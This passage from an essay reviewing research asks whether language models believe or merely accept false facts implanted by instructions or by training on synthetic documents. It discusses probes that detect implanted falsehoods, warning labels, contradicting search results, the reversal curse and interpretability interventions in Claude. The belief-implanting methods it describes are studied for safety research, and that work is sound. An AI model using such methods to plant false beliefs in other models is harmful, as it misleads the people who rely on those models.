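Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on true and false statements of general knowledge and applied them to the implanted facts. For most facts other than the egregious ones, the probes classified the implanted falsehood as true and the truth it replaced as false, whether the falsehood was implanted through instructions or training.

The researchers then made the test harder by looking for any single direction in the network's activity that would separate the falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe to find such a direction using 59 of the 60 facts, then tested it on the one left out. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, however the researchers had implanted them. They missed only falsehoods that were already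 plausible and that the model had learned from synthetic documents. These were all those about recent events and three of the five about earlier ones.

A probe's ability to pick out a falsehood does not show that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and one of the probes seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was. Likewise, a person may remember learning something from an odd source and still believe it.

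### Whether instructed facts are merely accepted

These results can be compared with acceptance in people, though Slocum and colleagues do not make this comparison and it is only one interpretation of their findings. The instructed model resembles the dispatcher who plans as if the bridge were closed. It reasons from the falsehood across tasks, but often gives the true answer when asked what it actually believes. The trained model relies on the falsehood without being told to, and still gives it when asked for its real opinion. It does so even in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the synthetic documents were in English.

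Their experiments with pretence support the comparison. When they told a model to pretend that a falsehood was true, it did well on open questions, but not when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. When a wrong answer would have caused real harm, it was also much more likely than the trained models to drop subtle falsehoods and those about earlier events. In another experiment, they trained a model on conversations in which it was told to pretend. Without those instructions, it no longer gave the falsehood. Pretending hadn't made the model believe it, just as playing her daughter's game doesn't make the driver believe that the plank is a bridge.

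Labelling the documents as false had much less effect. The researchers put a warning at the top of every document, in one version saying that it was a fake from "Makebelievistan", but this weakened the model's belief only in the egregious falsehoods. The model could recognise the warnings when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. The distracted students in the experiments by Gilbert and colleagues similarly took statements for true after seeing them labelled false. But the model's behaviour may have a simpler explanation than a tendency to believe whatever one understands. Training rewards a model for predicting the words of each document, whether or not the document begins with a warning.

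The comparison with acceptance fails in two ways. The dispatcher does not abandon her premise when someone argues that it is false, since she never thought it was true. So the instructed model resembles her when it gives its actual view, but not when it abandons the premise during a debate. She has also adopted a policy, and these experiments don't show that a model has one.

If the instructed model still believed the truth while working from the falsehood, one might expect a probe to find the truth marked as true, but the standard probes found the opposite. They may have detected which answer the conversation called for rather than what the model believed. If so, they can't help decide whether the model believed the falsehood or only accepted it.

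The method of teaching also doesn't determine whether a model believes a proposition or merely accepts it. If a dispatcher informs a chatbot that the north bridge closed this morning, and nothing the chatbot has learned conflicts with this, it is more natural to say that the chatbot believes her. The model trained on the cube law behaves rather like someone who merely accepts it, since it uses the law for calculations but rejects it when asked what is wrong.

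In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) counted a model as believing a falsehood in its instructions only if the model acted on it and never named the instructions as its source, even in its private reasoning. In one test, the original Qwen3-8B acted on the falsehood 30 per cent of the time, but did so without naming the source only 8 per cent of the time.

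They then trained the model on documents about many different falsehoods, with each document's falsehood stated beforehand in a marked place in the instructions. They wanted the model to treat anything in that place as its own knowledge. On simple questions about falsehoods it had never seen, the share of answers that met their standard rose from 9 per cent to 65 per cent after training on 100 falsehoods, and to 86 per cent after 10,000. One such model, told that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, "remembered" this in its reasoning and worked out that the company was 28 years old. These models still gave up the falsehood when contradicted more often than models trained on a single falsehood. With a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the training raised the share of answers that relied on the falsehood to about 90 per cent, but no more than 20 per cent of answers relied on it without mentioning the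 source.

Naming a source is weak evidence against belief. Price believed that Britain was once joined to the Continent on the authority of geologists, and would have cited them as his source. An unwillingness to vouch for the source would suggest acceptance without belief, as when the dispatcher says, "We have to treat it as closed." Sutradhar and Roger's measure does not distinguish between citing a source one trusts and citing a source without vouching for it.

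### When a document contradicts the training

An agent often finds text that conflicts with what its model learned in training. Slocum and colleagues simulated this by giving models trained on a falsehood the results of a web search that set out the truth in detail. The models' reliance on the falsehood fell substantially, far more than when someone told them to doubt themselves or argued with them. When the original model, which had learned the truth in training, received search results that supported the falsehood, it moved towards the falsehood about as far for most kinds of fact. The drop is therefore not strong evidence that the trained models had kept the truth all along.

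So the models responded to the documents themselves, not only to whether the documents were right. Web documents had the most effect on them, and a description in the standing instructions had the least. A user's claims had more effect the more confident and authoritative they were.

The trained models may still have believed the falsehood at first, since people also give up beliefs when they read good evidence against them. Shah and Velleman's requirement that a belief respond to evidence counts in the models' favour. But a good believer also notices when a document is unreliable, and the original model accepted false search results about things it knew. The falsehood will also return in the next conversation unless the agent keeps a note of what it found.

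### Combining and reversing what a model has learned

Earlier experiments suggested that models could do much less with facts they had learned. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models trained on "A is B" did not learn "B is A". Its experiments used invented celebrities so that the models could not have seen the facts before, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains. A model might learn that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" but fail to name her when asked who directed it.

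Anyone who believes that Barrington is the director can normally answer both questions, so this looks like a serious failure of inferential integration. It may partly be a failure of recall. A student of French may know what a French word means but be unable to recall it when given the English. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the problem persisted even with trillions of words of training text, which they attributed to how rarely most things are mentioned. Training models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact, greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) returns to the problem.

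Models also had trouble combining facts. If a model learns from one document that Ada Finch leads the bridge repair crew, and from another that she lives in Milton, it should be able to say where the crew's leader lives. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes an experiment with invented facts like these and four models, including GPT-4o. The models recalled each fact perfectly, and they usually combined the facts correctly when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance.

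More recent work shows that models can combine some facts without writing anything down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) studies Anthropic's Claude models with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the network's internal activity that, on average, makes the model more likely to use that word now or later. Researchers can then read which words are active at each stage, or replace one with another.

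Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answered 8, and partway through the network the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Over 50 such questions, replacing the unstated middle step produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Replacing the middle step worked at an earlier stage of the network than replacing the answer did, which suggests that the model used the animal to find the number, and that the result was not just due to some trace of "6" in the direction for "ant".

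These results don't contradict the 2024 experiment, because spiders appear in thousands of different texts that models were trained on, whereas the invented facts were new to them. The paraphrase experiment by Slocum and colleagues suggests that such variety matters. But their bakery estimates can't show that a model combines newly taught facts without writing out its steps, because the model could write them out. Whether this matters depends on the account of belief. Kaplan and Schubert would not count a conclusion as already believed if it took deliberate work to reach. But the two premises can still be beliefs if the model readily combines them in writing, just as a person may believe each line of a long sum and need a pencil to add it up.

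### One internal state with many uses

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the same information is available for different kinds of reasoning. They asked Claude for the capital of France, its main language, its continent and so on, each time replacing the direction for "France" with that for "China". Claude then gave China's capital, language and continent. Several operations therefore seem to use the same representation, since a separate record for each question would have needed a separate change.

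They repeated the test with countries, months, animals and number words. The right answer for the substituted item was the model's top answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. The test worked best with countries and poorly with number words. Failures were most common when the lens had detected little trace of the original item to replace, so the model may have stored that information in some other form.

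The model also used information that did not pass through these representations. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these representations. Claude said the passage was in French when asked about its language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

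The length of a line gave a similar result. Claude could break lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared there, and changing them changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the same change turned the answer from "F" to "S".

The information that keeps Claude writing in Spanish or breaking its lines resembles Stich's stored rules of grammar. But Claude could use the line length in its general reasoning as soon as a question required it, while the woman in Stich's example could never reason from her grammar rule. By Stich's test, the line length is therefore a better candidate for belief than the rule, even while Claude is using it only to break lines.

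A thought can be available for many kinds of reasoning without being a belief, since suppositions and passing thoughts are available in this way too. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out an unrelated sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens. Claude was representing fruit, but it had not taken any proposition about fruit to be true. Most of these experiments also concern single words. To believe that the north bridge is open, a model has to represent the bridge and its being open together, and treat the combination as true.

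Sutradhar and Roger used the same lens to look for signs of how a model regards a whole statement. They measured how active words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" became inside Qwen3-8B when its instructions contained a falsehood. In the original model, these words were much more active than when it had no such instructions. In the model they had trained to believe its instructions, the words were similarly active for false and true statements. The original model was processing answers written by the trained model, so this does not quite show it relying on a premise while marking it as false. But they found similar results when the models had read the instructions and not yet answered. A model that went on to plan from such a premise, with those words still active, would match the dispatcher better than one that merely changed its answer in a debate.
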